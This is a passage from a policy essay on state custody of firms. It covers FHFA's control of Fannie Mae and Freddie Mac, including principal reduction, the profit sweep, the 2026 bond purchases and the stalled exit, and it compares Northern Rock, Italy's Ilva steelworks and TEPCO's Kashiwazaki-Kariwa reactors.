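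Watt took over in January 2014 and kept the ban on forgiveness until 14 April 2016, when he lifted it for a single round of offers. FHFA's *Principal Reduction Modification* (2016) limits the programme to people who lived in the home, owed more than 115% of its value but no more than $250,000, and were at least 90 days behind on payments as of 1 March 2016. FHFA expected about 33,000 borrowers to qualify. The company would defer the excess debt, then forgive it once the borrower had made three payments on time. A household owing $200,000, including arrears, on a house worth $160,000 would have had $16,000 cancelled.

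The date removed DeMarco's main near-term objection. It had already passed when FHFA announced the programme, so nobody could default in order to qualify. FHFA could have proposed a similar date in 2012, but borrowers might then have expected a second round, because millions were still underwater and HAMP was still taking applications.

Watt did not need a new law for the programme. FHFA based it on Section 110, which DeMarco had cited when he refused, and quoted the section's reference to a "reduction in loan principal". DeMarco's refusal had rested on his own judgement of costs and benefits, and it did not bind Watt.

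By 2016, however, the number of underwater borrowers at the two companies had fallen by 80% in four years. The National Consumer Law Center called the programme "Very Modest and Very Late" in the title of its paper, *The Federal Housing Finance Agency’s Principal Reduction Modification Program*. Geithner had hoped to reach half a million borrowers, and the programme covered about 7% of that number. DeMarco's decision lasted less than four years, but the delay meant that most of those borrowers never got help from the programme.

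## What happens when custody outlasts the emergency?

The emergency was over by the time Watt allowed his single round of principal forgiveness in 2016. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had returned to profit in 2012, and far fewer of their borrowers were underwater. But FHFA remained conservator, and administrations of both parties kept finding uses for the two profitable companies, whose managers had to follow orders.

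### Revenue for the Treasury

The 2012 profit sweep brought in far more money than any other use. Under the original terms, a company that had drawn $100 billion of rescue money owed the Treasury a fixed dividend of $10 billion a year. If it earned $25 billion, it could keep the other $15 billion as a cushion against later losses. Under the sweep, it had to hand over all $25 billion once its net worth reached a permitted buffer. It owed nothing in a year without profits, which helped a weak company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the buffer started at $3 billion and was to shrink by $600 million a year until it reached zero.

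The companies therefore could not build up the capital they needed to leave custody, however much they earned. The Treasury and FHFA relaxed the terms in stages. They restored the $3 billion buffer in 2017, and in September 2019 they let Fannie Mae keep up to $25 billion and Freddie Mac up to $20 billion. In January 2021 they raised those limits to whatever a new capital rule required.

Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager whose firm owns shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, says the two companies have paid the Treasury a total of $300 billion, against $191 billion of rescue money (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). The payments counted as dividends, not repayments, so they did not reduce the Treasury's original stake.

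The fee that Congress added in 2011 raises much less, but it has lasted longer than the tax cut it paid for, which ended after 2012. Congress later used an infrastructure law to extend the fee until 2032. On a $300,000 thirty-year loan at 6.5% interest, the fee adds up to about $2,800 over ten years. If the household keeps the loan for all thirty years and the fee lasts that long, the total is about $5,900.

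Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, counts this money as income and then deducts it as an expense because the company passes it on to the Treasury. The deduction for home loans was $1.84 billion in the first half of 2026, including some smaller charges.

### Social goals in both directions

One of those smaller charges goes to affordable housing funds. FHFA suspended it in 2008 and restored it in 2015. The companies pay 0.042% of the value of the mortgages they buy, which is a one-time charge of $126 on a $300,000 loan. Fannie Mae provided $241 billion of mortgage finance in the first half of 2026, which implies a payment of roughly $100 million. It therefore pays far more into the general budget than into the housing funds.

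In 2022 FHFA, by then under President Biden, turned to inequality in lending. It joined seven other federal bodies in reminding lenders that they could set up special purpose credit programmes, which Congress had authorised in 1976. Lenders must otherwise ignore race, sex and national origin, but these programmes may consider them to help a disadvantaged group. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took part in these programmes and drew up "equitable housing finance" plans. FHFA told them to make mortgage servicers keep data that could help reveal discrimination.

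A 2023 change to the companies' upfront fees was more controversial. Conservative critics said that FHFA was punishing borrowers with good credit to subsidise those with bad credit. Most borrowers did pay more under the new schedule, but those with a low risk of default still paid less than those with a high risk. The Congressional Research Service adds that the extra revenue could help the companies build the capital they needed to leave custody.

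Under Trump, FHFA reversed course. On 25 March 2025 Pulte ordered both companies to stop taking part in special purpose credit programmes, and in July FHFA proposed to repeal the regulation behind the equity plans. It also lowered the companies' lending targets for 2026 to 2028. The target share of home-purchase loans fell from 25% to 21% for low-income households and from 6% to 3.5% for very low-income households.

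Neither administration needed a new law, because both could use FHFA's existing powers over the companies, though for opposite purposes. The programmes differed in how quickly they could end. FHFA had written the equity plans into a regulation, so it had to publish a proposal and invite comments before repealing it, whereas a single directive ended the credit programmes. Those had run for about three years with FHFA's encouragement, which was too short to show whether they worked. The Congressional Research Service points out that a proper evaluation would have to follow the borrowers through several housing cycles.

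### The order to buy bonds

Trump's order of 8 January 2026 relied on the fact that when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy more mortgage-backed securities, the price of those securities rises and their yield falls. Lenders can then sell new mortgages on better terms and may pass some of the gain on to borrowers.

There was a precedent for this. Before 2008 the companies actively traded their own securities, and the Congressional Research Service credits that trading with lowering borrowers' costs when the market was thin. After the rescue, the government made the companies shrink their portfolios, which reduced their ability to do this. The administration could therefore argue that it was restoring an old function. Trump also thought the companies could afford it. Bloomberg Law reported that, in the post announcing the order, he said that not selling them in his first term had let them build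 up $200 billion in cash.

At the end of 2025 the companies held about $223 billion in cash and short-term investments, much of which they keep to pay their debts if borrowing becomes difficult. Fannie Mae paid for its bonds partly by not replacing short-term investments as they matured and partly by borrowing. Its debt rose from $130 billion in December to $189 billion in July.

#### How much could they buy?

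Published figures for the limits on the companies' holdings disagree, mainly because there were two limits that covered different things.

The Treasury's rescue contract limits the total mortgage assets, including loans and bonds, that each company can own. The Congressional Research Service gives the limit as $250 billion per company, the figure set in 2012, but both companies give it as $225 billion in their 2026 reports.

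FHFA had its own, tighter limit on bonds. Slodysko reports that the limit was once as low as $25 billion for each company and was $40 billion until 12 January 2026, when FHFA raised it to $225 billion. Fannie Mae already held $71.5 billion of mortgage securities by then, but that published total includes securities connected with its work turning lenders' loans into bonds, and FHFA's limit probably did not cover those securities.

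Slodysko calculated that the new limit would let the companies buy about $170 billion more than Trump had ordered. Pulte replied that FHFA had only given them "legal flexibility" and that they would not exceed $200 billion. But the Treasury's limit was the more important one. The companies already owned $271.7 billion of mortgage assets at the end of 2025, so the most they could add was

$450 billion − $271.7 billion = $178.3 billion.

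The true figure was somewhat lower, because part of the value of certain interest-only securities also counts toward the Treasury's limit. The companies could not have added the full $200 billion unless they reduced their loan holdings or the Treasury changed the contract.

#### What they bought

Fannie Mae's *Monthly Summary* (2026) and the equivalent report from Freddie Mac (2026) give each company's holdings of agency securities. These are mortgage-backed securities guaranteed by one of the two companies or by Ginnie Mae, a government agency.

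| End of month | Fannie Mae ($ billion) | Freddie Mac ($ billion) | Together ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 61.4 |
| December 2025 | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |
| March 2026 | 104.9 | 56.3 | 161.2 |
| April 2026 | 110.5 | 56.2 | 166.6 |
| July 2026 | 99.7 | 54.7 | 154.4 |

The companies were buying heavily well before Trump's post. They added $55 billion in the last five months of 2025, after FHFA granted several small increases in their limits. They added another $51 billion between December and April, but their holdings then fell $12 billion by the end of July. The net increase since the order was $38 billion, less than a fifth of the $200 billion Trump announced.

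Total purchases were higher because the companies also had to replace bonds that households had paid off. But to support prices, they needed to reduce the amount of bonds other investors held, and the net increase is a better measure of that.

#### What happened to mortgage rates

Mortgage rates fell briefly after the announcement. Edward Pinto, a former Fannie Mae executive now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Slodysko that they rose again after Trump threatened to take over Greenland. The average thirty-year rate was 6.38% at the end of March and 6.49% at the end of June.

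Rates on mortgages tend to follow the yield on long-term Treasury bonds, which the companies' purchases would hardly affect. A better place to look for an effect is the spread, the gap between the two. Fannie Mae's quarterly report gives these figures:

| End of June | Thirty-year mortgage rate | Ten-year Treasury yield | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6.77% | 4.23% | 2.54 points |
| 2026 | 6.49% | 4.47% | 2.02 points |

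The spread narrowed by about half a percentage point, which is why mortgages became cheaper even though Treasury yields rose. Some of the narrowing came before Trump's order, since FHFA (2025) was already welcoming it on 10 December. The purchases may still have contributed to that early narrowing, because the companies were also buying bonds then. But they added only about $99 billion of bonds between July 2025 and June 2026, less than 1% of the $13 trillion mortgage market, so the purchases are unlikely to explain most of the change.

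If the purchases lowered mortgage rates by 0.1 percentage points, a household taking out a $300,000 loan would save about $20 a month. That would roughly cancel the fee it pays because of the 2011 payroll tax cut. Congress could have given borrowers a similar saving by ending the fee, but it would have had to find the revenue elsewhere.

#### Were the critics right?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the plan a "smoke screen" that would do little to lower rates over the long term. Pinto, on the political right, expected its effect to be "fleeting". Other critics argued that cheaper borrowing would mostly push up house prices unless builders supplied more homes. According to Cambridge Associates' *Will the Trump Administration’s Affordability Policies Jump-Start the US Residential Real Estate*, the spread was already almost back to its historical average and had little room to narrow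 further. The figures so far fit a small effect better than a large one, although they cannot separate the effect of the purchases from other causes.

Critics also worried about risk. Jim Parrott, a housing adviser to President Obama, feared a return to the large portfolios that had done so much damage before 2008. Each company estimates how much value it would lose if interest rates suddenly moved half a percentage point in the wrong direction. The combined estimate rose from $1.2 billion in December 2025 to $3.7 billion in July 2026, but was still only about 2% of the companies' combined net worth. Their portfolios totalled $313 billion in July, compared with $1.5 trillion in mid-2008.

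The companies also earn interest on the bonds. Fannie Mae's net interest income from its portfolios was $297 million higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the company told investors the purchases were generating "viable economic returns". At the present scale, the order probably gave borrowers a small benefit and exposed the companies to a manageable risk. The change in the rules may matter more, because a later director could order much larger purchases without changing FHFA's limit again.

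### Mortgage records and political opponents

A mortgage application lists a household's income, debts and other homes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold millions of these records, so Pulte's fraud referrals raised the question of whether he had used them.

Trump cited one of the referrals in August 2025 when he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, who denied wrongdoing and sued. In October, after another referral, a grand jury indicted New York's attorney general, Letitia James. A federal judge dismissed the charges in November because the prosecutor had no lawful appointment, and did not decide whether James had misled her lender. The Government Accountability Office agreed to examine the complaints about improper searches at Fannie Mae, but they remain allegations.

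Custody made it harder for anyone inside the companies to check what Pulte was doing. He has chaired Fannie Mae's board since March 2025, and FHFA's general counsel also sits on it. During conservatorship, the directors owe their duties only to FHFA, not to the company or its shareholders. Slodysko reports that Pulte presided over the dismissal of ethics officials at Fannie Mae who were investigating him and his allies. An ordinary company's board might have protected those officials, or at least hired someone independent to continue their work.

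According to Fortune (2025), Fannie Mae's head of marketing, Lauren Smith, gave Freddie Mac confidential information about Fannie Mae's mortgage pricing while acting on Pulte's behalf. Malloy Evans, a senior Fannie Mae executive, told her in an October email that this was a problem. Others at the company feared accusations that the two rivals were colluding to fix mortgage rates. As their regulator, FHFA is allowed to see both companies' data, but the companies still compete for lenders' business.

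In June 2026 Trump gave Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence, overseeing agencies including the CIA and the National Security Agency. MortgagePoint's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Privatization Effort Faces New Questions* (2026) describes doubts about whether he would still manage to take the companies public. Having one official in charge of both the country's intelligence agencies and its largest mortgage companies is also a reason for stricter controls on the mortgage records, even without evidence that any of them reached an intelligence agency.

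### Why the exit stalled

Trump's first administration had tried to prepare the companies for release. The Real Deal reports that the administration's plan raised their capital requirement from $23.5 billion to $283 billion, which critics considered excessive and likely to raise mortgage rates. Congress would not support the plan, investors doubted it would work, and President Biden's FHFA director, Sandra Thompson, opposed privatisation.

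The second attempt was less ambitious from the start. *Trump moving to ‘monetize’ Freddie and Fannie, retain control* (Real Estate News, 2025) reports that Trump planned to take the companies public but still oversee them. By November 2025, Pulte expected them to stay in conservatorship while Trump considered a limited share sale (RISMedia, 2025). In June 2026, Trump said of the sale, "It's not a rush" (Hiru News). On 20 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to tackle the ownership question in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*).

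Capital was the most obvious obstacle. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, puts the companies' combined requirement at $328 billion and their net worth in early 2026 at $179 billion, which suggests a gap of $149 billion. Kaufman (2026), in *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put*, gives the gap as the full $328 billion. The difference is the Treasury's $192 billion stake, which does not count as regulatory capital. Without it, the companies have no capital left:

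$179 billion − $192 billion = −$13 billion.

The government could close much of this gap by giving up its stake. Ackman wants the Treasury to treat the companies' past dividends as repayment of the rescue money, which would remove the claim. That would also greatly benefit private shareholders, including Ackman, a prominent Trump donor. GBH (2026) reports that even a partial sale could generate billions of dollars for some of Trump's main supporters.

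Even without the Treasury's claim, Fannie Mae would be about $70 billion short of its requirement. Its net worth grew by $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take nearly five years to catch up. A small share sale would not help much. In August 2025 Bessent estimated that selling 3% to 6% of the companies could raise $30 billion or more (Structured Finance Association, *Bessent Says Decisions on GSEs to Come out in September or October*, 2025). $30 billion is about a fifth of the $149 billion gap, and the sale would reduce the gap only if the money went to the companies rather than the Treasury.

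Mortgage rates were the other main obstacle. Bessent's "one requirement" for privatisation, quoted by ResiClub, was that mortgage spreads should not widen. Investors might demand a higher return if they became less sure the government would back the companies' guarantees. Private owners might also raise fees to earn more on their capital. This risk matters more now that the companies have grown. Michel (2026), in *Never Truly Private*, finds that they dominate a larger share of the mortgage market than when they failed.

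These obstacles could have stopped the exit by themselves. They were a major reason the first attempt failed, years before the order to buy $200 billion of bonds. McAlinden notes that other business, including the conflict with Iran and disputes over tariffs, also took up the administration's time. And the bond purchases did not clearly hinder a sale, since the extra income could have made the companies more attractive to investors.

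Still, the companies' usefulness probably made delay easier. Trump wanted to keep control even after a share sale, and in January he said his earlier decision not to sell the companies was why they could now afford the bonds. Because he could order those purchases, he had little reason to rush a sale that might raise mortgage rates before an election. Georgetown's Steers Center says the conservatorships have become a "politically convenient operating model", which fits both parties' behaviour since 2012.

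Ackman used the same point to argue for release. He warned in October 2026 that a Democratic administration could use the companies in ways that threatened the Republican Party, and he urged Trump to release them by the end of 2027. A government that expects to lose power has a stronger reason to give up this kind of control, but it may have too little time left to do so. Trump's first administration published its exit plan in October 2019 and finished the capital rule in December 2020, a month before it left office.

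## Do plans to shrink or shut a seized firm hold?

In 2026 Trump ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy bonds, which enlarged portfolios that earlier administrations had made them shrink. Other governments have reversed course more sharply with firms they controlled. Britain nationalised a mortgage bank, set about shrinking it, and a year later told it to lend more. In Italy, a judge seized a steelworks' furnaces over deadly pollution, but the government kept the plant running for fourteen years, until other judges closed it in 2026. Japan took control of a power company after a nuclear disaster and counted on its idle reactors to help pay for the damage.

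Three cases like these can't show how often such plans are reversed. They are relevant because people fought over whether the firm should keep operating, which doesn't happen when a receiver quietly closes a failed company. Nobody proposes to restart Tokyo Electric Power's wrecked reactors at Fukushima, for instance, and they have stayed shut. Legally, only Ilva's commissioners were custodians in the strict sense, because the state owned Northern Rock and held most of the votes in Tokyo Electric Power.

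### Northern Rock

In 2007 savers learned that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the government for help, and rushed to withdraw their money. The government lent the bank billions and looked for a buyer. According to the National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), two private bidders made proposals, but both wanted the Treasury to risk large sums for a long time and offered taxpayers little in return. The Treasury nationalised the bank in February 2008.

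Northern Rock then had three years to repay the emergency support, mainly by encouraging customers to move their mortgages to other lenders. A bank cannot demand early repayment from someone who pays on time, but it can offer poor terms when a fixed-rate deal ends. When a customer refinanced with another bank, Northern Rock could use the money to repay the Treasury.

This worked faster than planned. *Northern Rock reports heavy losses in 2008* shows that in the first year, new mortgage lending fell from £29.5 billion to £2.9 billion, and the bank cut its government loan from £26.9 billion to £8.9 billion.

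But every departing customer needed a new lender, and by the end of 2008 other banks were cutting back on lending too. RTÉ reported that house prices had fallen 20% in a year. The publicly owned bank was making a shortage of mortgages worse. In February 2009 Northern Rock announced that it would instead lend up to £14 billion over two years, partly with government money. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, said that because of the problems in the mortgage market "it would be better for Northern Rock to maintain lending" (4NI's *Northern Rock to begin mortgage lending again*).

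The new goal was to support the wider economy, so this was repurposing. The Treasury owned the bank, so it didn't have to overrule anyone. It also had a good argument, since the original plan assumed other lenders would take the customers. Lending of £7 billion a year was less than a quarter of what the bank had lent in 2007.

The Birmingham Post reported in spring 2009 that Northern Rock had delayed its timetable for repaying taxpayers and that its debt to the state had risen again, to £9.8 billion. The share of its borrowers more than three months behind had grown from 2.9% to 3.7% since December. Its new loans were much safer than those arrears suggest, averaging 48% of the home's value in the first quarter, according to MPA's *Northern Rock has another £4.45bn to lend in 2009* (2009).

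The bank had planned to lend up to £5 billion in 2009, but it lent only about £550 million in the first three months. At that pace it would have lent less in 2009 than in 2008, when it was trying to shrink. But applications rose by about 70% in March, after the bank offered better deals.

A bank with state backing can also undercut private rivals when it expands. The Office of Fair Trading's review (OFT 2009) found no significant harm to competition, but it covered the period when Northern Rock was still shrinking.

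To support the new lending, the Treasury split the bank in two. One company kept the toxic assets, and the other became a "good bank" that would make new mortgages. Virgin Money bought the good bank for £747 million in late 2011. The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* judged the split reasonable at the time, but found that the Treasury had relied on a business plan from the bank's managers that soon proved optimistic, and had gone ahead without further detailed analysis of what the split would mean for taxpayers. The auditors put the final net cost to taxpayers at around £2 billion. *NAO backs Northern Rock sale* (Russell, 2012) reports that they did not think the alternative would have served taxpayers better, so the change of plan probably did not cause the loss.

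### How Ilva kept running after a judge seized it

Ilva's plant in Taranto, a port in southern Italy, is the country's largest steelworks. The state sold it to the Riva family in 1995. Most of its pollution comes from the "hot area", where coke ovens and blast furnaces turn ore and coal into liquid iron. Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026) lists hazards including fumes, fine dust, and asbestos in parts of the furnaces.

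A judge in Taranto seized the plant's hot area in July 2012, during an investigation into an environmental disaster. Court-appointed experts had estimated that industrial emissions caused 386 deaths in the city over thirteen years, or about 30 a year. Such estimates compare death rates among people with more and less exposure, so nobody could say which residents the pollution had killed. The estimate also covers years when the plant made far more steel than it did later.

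The furnaces kept running. In December 2012 the government issued a decree that allowed a plant of "strategic national interest" to keep producing for up to 36 months, even if a judge had seized it, as long as it followed its environmental permit. Judges in Taranto asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law, arguing that it sacrificed the right to health.

The Court refused in judgment 85 of 2013. It reasoned that no constitutional right automatically outranks the others, because one that did would become a "tyrant" over them. Parliament could therefore weigh health against jobs, as long as it did not sacrifice either completely. The Court thought health was still protected because the plant had to meet the conditions in its permit.

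That reasoning depended on someone enforcing the permit. In June 2013 the government put a commissioner in charge of Ilva, with orders to both run the works and clean it up. The state had taken custody because the owners had not dealt with the pollution, but it now relied on keeping the polluting furnaces running so that workers were paid and Italian industry had steel. Governments kept postponing the clean-up deadline, eventually to August 2023.

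The Constitutional Court was stricter in judgment 58 of 2018. A worker had died of burns at one of the blast furnaces in June 2015, and a judge had seized that furnace. Within weeks the government issued another decree to keep it running, on the sole condition that the company draw up a safety plan within 30 days. The Court struck down the decree because Parliament had given production too much weight and had required no immediate protection for the workers.

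The 2013 and 2018 rulings are consistent. A government could keep a seized plant open under binding conditions, but not in return for a promise to write them. But the 2018 ruling came more than two and a half years after the decree, so the government had already got most of what it wanted.

ArcelorMittal, a multinational steel company, took over the works in 2018. The state put the operating company, by then called Acciaierie d'Italia, back into special administration in 2024. In Il Foglio's *Ilva is at the end of the line* (2026), Stefano Firpo, director of the business association Assonime, called the whole period a "collective delusion" that Italy could always gain a little more time. Firpo wanted the state to pay for the clean-up and for electric furnaces, and he cited Britain's support for closing the blast furnaces at Port Talbot.

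### The residents' case

Prosecutors had initiated the 2012 seizure, but a group of Taranto residents brought the case that eventually closed the hot area, in a civil court in Milan. Before deciding, the judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the EU's law on industrial emissions.

In June 2024, the EU Court ruled that authorities must assess a plant's effects on human health before they grant or renew its permit, and that the permit must cover all the harmful substances the plant can be expected to emit. If a plant poses serious and significant dangers to health or the environment, the authorities must suspend its operation rather than keep extending its deadline to comply.

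This made the method that had worked in 2012 much weaker by 2026. A national decree cannot override EU law, and Italian judges must set aside any decree that conflicts with it.

The Milan court ordered a suspension on health grounds in late February 2026, but the company could avoid it by completing the required environmental work. The Milan Court of Appeal went further in a decision released on 27 July, ordering the whole hot area to shut within 90 days. According to Argus Media's *Court orders Ilva to halt hot-end operations* (2026), it did so because the plant's 2025 environmental permit did not adequately address the remaining asbestos or the fine dust.

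According to EUROMETAL's *Milan appeal court orders shutdown of ADI’s hot area* (2026), the court would allow a restart only if the company removed all the asbestos and brought dust emissions down to the legal limits. Antonio Gozzi, the president of the steel industry's association, replied that asbestos was inseparable from blast furnace technology and that the ruling was "like demanding that a car operate without an engine". If Gozzi is right, the existing furnaces can never meet the terms, and the suspension is effectively permanent.

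### Who wanted Ilva open

The group has just under 10,000 direct employees. Demonstrators in Taranto put the total at 20,000, including contractors and the staff of the company that owns the site. Mills in Genoa, Novi Ligure and Racconigi depended on Taranto's steel. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Former Ilva site* (2026) reports that four unions held an eight-hour strike on 3 August, and that business groups asked the government for a decree "to avert a socio-economic disaster". The unions wanted a cleaner plant and a state guarantee of the jobs during the change, and they complained that two years had passed without either.

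The government also had money at stake, because its loans had kept the plant going. In July officials were discussing another €100 million. The industry minister, Adolfo Urso, had told Parliament in March that each day without one blast furnace cost €4 million, or about €1.5 billion a year. Prosecutors had seized that furnace to preserve evidence after a fire in May 2025, and Italy's highest court of appeal, the Court of Cassation, kept it under seizure in June 2026 (Palmiotti, in *Former Ilva*). Urso was arguing for the furnace's release, so his estimate may be too high.

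The commissioners fought the shutdown as well. The company that owns the steelworks, which is also in special administration, appealed to the Court of Cassation on 14 August. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Former Ilva* (2026) describes an 82-page appeal with fourteen grounds. It mainly argued that the case belonged in the administrative courts and that the Milan judges had taken over a decision that was for the environmental authorities to make. The company's lawyers also argued that a permit is supposed to tighten gradually as studies are completed, so it need not settle every measure at the start.

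Gradual tightening is sensible when nobody yet understands a risk, but it is harder to defend fourteen years after a judge seized the plant, when residents complain that the studies and deadlines never end. Their lawyer, Maurizio Rizzo Striano, thought the appeal had no hope and suspected it was meant to delay the matter until after the general election.

Many people expected the government to find a way to avoid an immediate closure. EUROMETAL's sources predicted in July that the government would offer guarantees on emissions to postpone the closure and save the sale of the company.

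### The furnaces go cold

A blast furnace that cools completely suffers permanent damage. Operators who want to pause production therefore keep it hot without making iron, so that it can be restarted later.

To preserve that possibility, the government issued a decree on 13 October allowing the commissioners to keep the furnaces and the steel shop hot until the Court of Cassation published the reasons for its coming decision. Those reasons were due by 15 December. Capra (2026), in *Italian decree buys Taranto additional time*, adds that the decree released the last part of an existing loan, believed to be about €40 million. Capra also reports that production had already stopped by then, although a later report in Il Post described one furnace as still in use. Unlike the 2012 decree, this one did not authorise the plant to make steel against a judge's order.

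The Court of Cassation rejected the appeals on 29 October. The company began shutting down the furnaces on 3 November, according to Il Post's *Sono iniziate le operazioni di spegnimento degli altiforni dell'ex ILVA di Taranto* (2026). On 6 November its general manager, Maurizio Saitta, told the unions that nothing was still lit. The commissioners did not wait, although the decree might have let them keep the furnaces hot for another month.

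The workers felt the effects at once. Acciaierie d'Italia asked to extend a state-supported lay-off scheme from 4,450 employees to as many as 8,622, including 6,964 in Taranto, according to il Giornale's *L’ex Ilva al tramonto, spenti tutti gli altiforni* (2026). The company also said it could no longer advance the lay-off payments. The government has promised the Genoa mill 35,000 tonnes of steel coil a month from January, which would let it keep working without Taranto.

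Two steelmakers, Italy's Arvedi and India's Jindal, submitted binding offers by the deadline of 8 November, although Il Post had expected the ruling to make a sale practically impossible (EUROMETAL's *Arvedi, Jindal submit offers for former Ilva assets* (2026)). Il Giornale's *Ilva, Jindal rilancia. Ma c’è un “trucco”* (2026) reports that by late November Jindal had raised its offer to €7.5 billion of investment, but about €2.5 billion of that would go to its plants in Oman. That left €5 billion for Italy, against Arvedi's €3 billion. The article also reports that Arvedi promised up to 6,000 jobs, compared with Jindal's 4,500, and that Jindal would build two electric furnaces.

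Electric furnaces would bring steelmaking back to Taranto without the coke ovens and blast furnaces that did most of the harm. A buyer could install them without reversing the shutdown. Taranto would still need a clean-up, though, and either offer would leave thousands of current workers without jobs. The commissioners had not chosen a bidder by the end of November, and Parliament had until 15 December to turn the October decree into permanent law.

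### Tokyo Electric Power's idle reactors

An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 caused meltdowns at three Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) reactors in Fukushima, and about 160,000 people fled. TEPCO could not pay for the compensation and clean-up, so in 2012 a state-backed fund invested ¥1 trillion and took a majority of the votes.

TEPCO also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, on the opposite coast. The tsunami did not hit it, but its seven reactors went out of service along with the rest of Japan's. In 2012, in its first recovery plan under state control, TEPCO assumed that the reactors would begin to restart in 2013. None restarted that year, but TEPCO continued to include them in its later recovery plans.

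The government approved the fifth plan on 26 January 2026. Jiji Press (2026) reports a forecast loss of ¥739.3 billion for the year to March 2026, followed by a profit of ¥256 billion. The profit forecast assumed that reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would be running.

That swing makes the restart look more important than it was. According to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, TEPCO had just recorded a loss of ¥903 billion for removing melted fuel at Fukushima. Without that charge, and ignoring tax, the year would have ended with a profit of

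¥903 billion − ¥739.3 billion ≈ ¥164 billion.

The underlying improvement was therefore about ¥92 billion. World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* puts the gain from running reactors 6 and 7 together at about ¥100 billion a year. If the two contribute equally, reactor 6 accounts for a little over half of the improvement and about a fifth of the forecast profit.

Japan IR also puts the expected compensation bill at ¥13.67 trillion. At ¥100 billion a year, the two reactors would need 137 years to earn that much. Restarting them helps TEPCO become a normal profitable company again, and perhaps attract the outside investors it wants, but their earnings alone cannot pay for Fukushima.

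### What had to happen before the restart

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after the disaster, cleared reactors 6 and 7 in December 2017 under new safety rules. TEPCO installed equipment including filtered vents, which let steam out of a damaged reactor while trapping most of the radioactive material, and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions like those at Fukushima (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*).

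The regulator then found serious security failures at the plant. One employee had entered the control room with a colleague's pass, and intruder-detection equipment had been broken for long periods. In 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which made a restart impossible, and lifted the ban only in December 2023. By custom, the company also needed local leaders' consent. Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, agreed in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly supported him a month later.

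TEPCO restarted reactor 6 on 21 January 2026. It had been idle for almost fourteen years, more than eight of them after the regulator first cleared it.

By June the government had another reason to want the reactor running. Yamaguchi reports that it was helping Japan meet heavy demand for electricity during a global oil crisis, and that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for more restarts. The government also approves TEPCO's business plans and backs its largest shareholder, so it gains in more than one way when a reactor runs.

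Two safety problems remain. The pool that holds reactor 6's used fuel was 88% full, and Japan has no permanent place to put the fuel. TEPCO also has to build a separate facility to keep the reactor under control after a terrorist attack, and the deadline for reactor 6 was September 2029. In November 2026 the company said it was reviewing the construction schedule because the concrete in part of the structure was uneven (日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026)). The late facility will also delay reactor 7 by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

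In August 2026 the regulator said it would relax the deadline for such facilities. Operators would still get five years to build one, but the period would start when the reactor begins running instead of when the regulator approves the construction plans. RYT9's *ญี่ปุ่นขยายเวลาก่อสร้างศูนย์รับมือก่อการร้าย* reports that the change means a reactor at another plant, Onagawa, won't have to stop in December. Under the same rule, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactor 6 would have until about the start of 2031.

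This has some logic, because an idle reactor is a less dangerous target than a running one. But the regulator announced the change when a working reactor was about to miss its deadline, much as Italian governments extended Ilva's. Unlike Ilva, TEPCO had already made the main changes to protect the reactor against an accident like Fukushima.

### Who could say no

| Case | Pressed for operation | Resisted | How long the stop lasted | Was the danger dealt with? |
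|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | The Treasury, as owner | Nobody with the power to refuse | One year of shrinking | Partly; the bank had repaid two-thirds of its state loan, but arrears were rising |
| Ilva, seizure of 2012 | Government, company, unions | Taranto judges | Under five months on paper; production never stopped | No |
| Ilva, shutdown of 2026 | Commissioners, unions, business groups | Residents, Milan judges, Court of Cassation | Still in force after a month | No, apart from the closure itself |
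| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | TEPCO, its state-backed shareholder, the prime minister | Nuclear regulator until 2023; local leaders withheld consent until 2025 | Almost fourteen years | Largely for accidents; the anti-terrorism facility and used fuel remain unresolved |

The people running these firms never defended the stop, and Ilva's commissioners went to the country's highest court to overturn it. This is understandable, because officials who have to meet a payroll or pay compensation are judged on whether they do, and a stopped plant makes that harder. At Taranto and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the stops lasted as long as a body outside the firm had the power to refuse permission and used it. No outside body protected Northern Rock's first plan, and probably none should have, because shrinking the bank had begun to hurt borrowers who had nothing to do with its collapse.

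Money alone did not decide whether these shutdowns held. TEPCO's reactor stayed off for eight years after the regulator first cleared it, although the company went without about ¥800 billion in that time, by World Nuclear News's estimate. Stopping the furnaces at Taranto also meant large financial losses, but these fell on workers who could strike and companies that could ask for a decree. The 30 deaths a year that experts estimated could not be tied to particular people. Residents who feared for their own health gained leverage when they found a court that could order the furnaces off and a law that the government could not amend by decree.

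## How are firms run when they are seized for national security?

In 2012 the Italian government kept Ilva's furnaces running by declaring the steelworks strategic. Governments that seize firms for national security usually fear that production will stop, move abroad or fall under hostile control, so they tell the custodian to keep the firm working. The custodian of a frozen AI lab would be told to do the opposite, though the two aims could conflict if the armed forces relied on the lab's models.

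A custodian ordered to keep a seized firm producing must still decide many things, including what to concede to anyone who can interrupt the supply.

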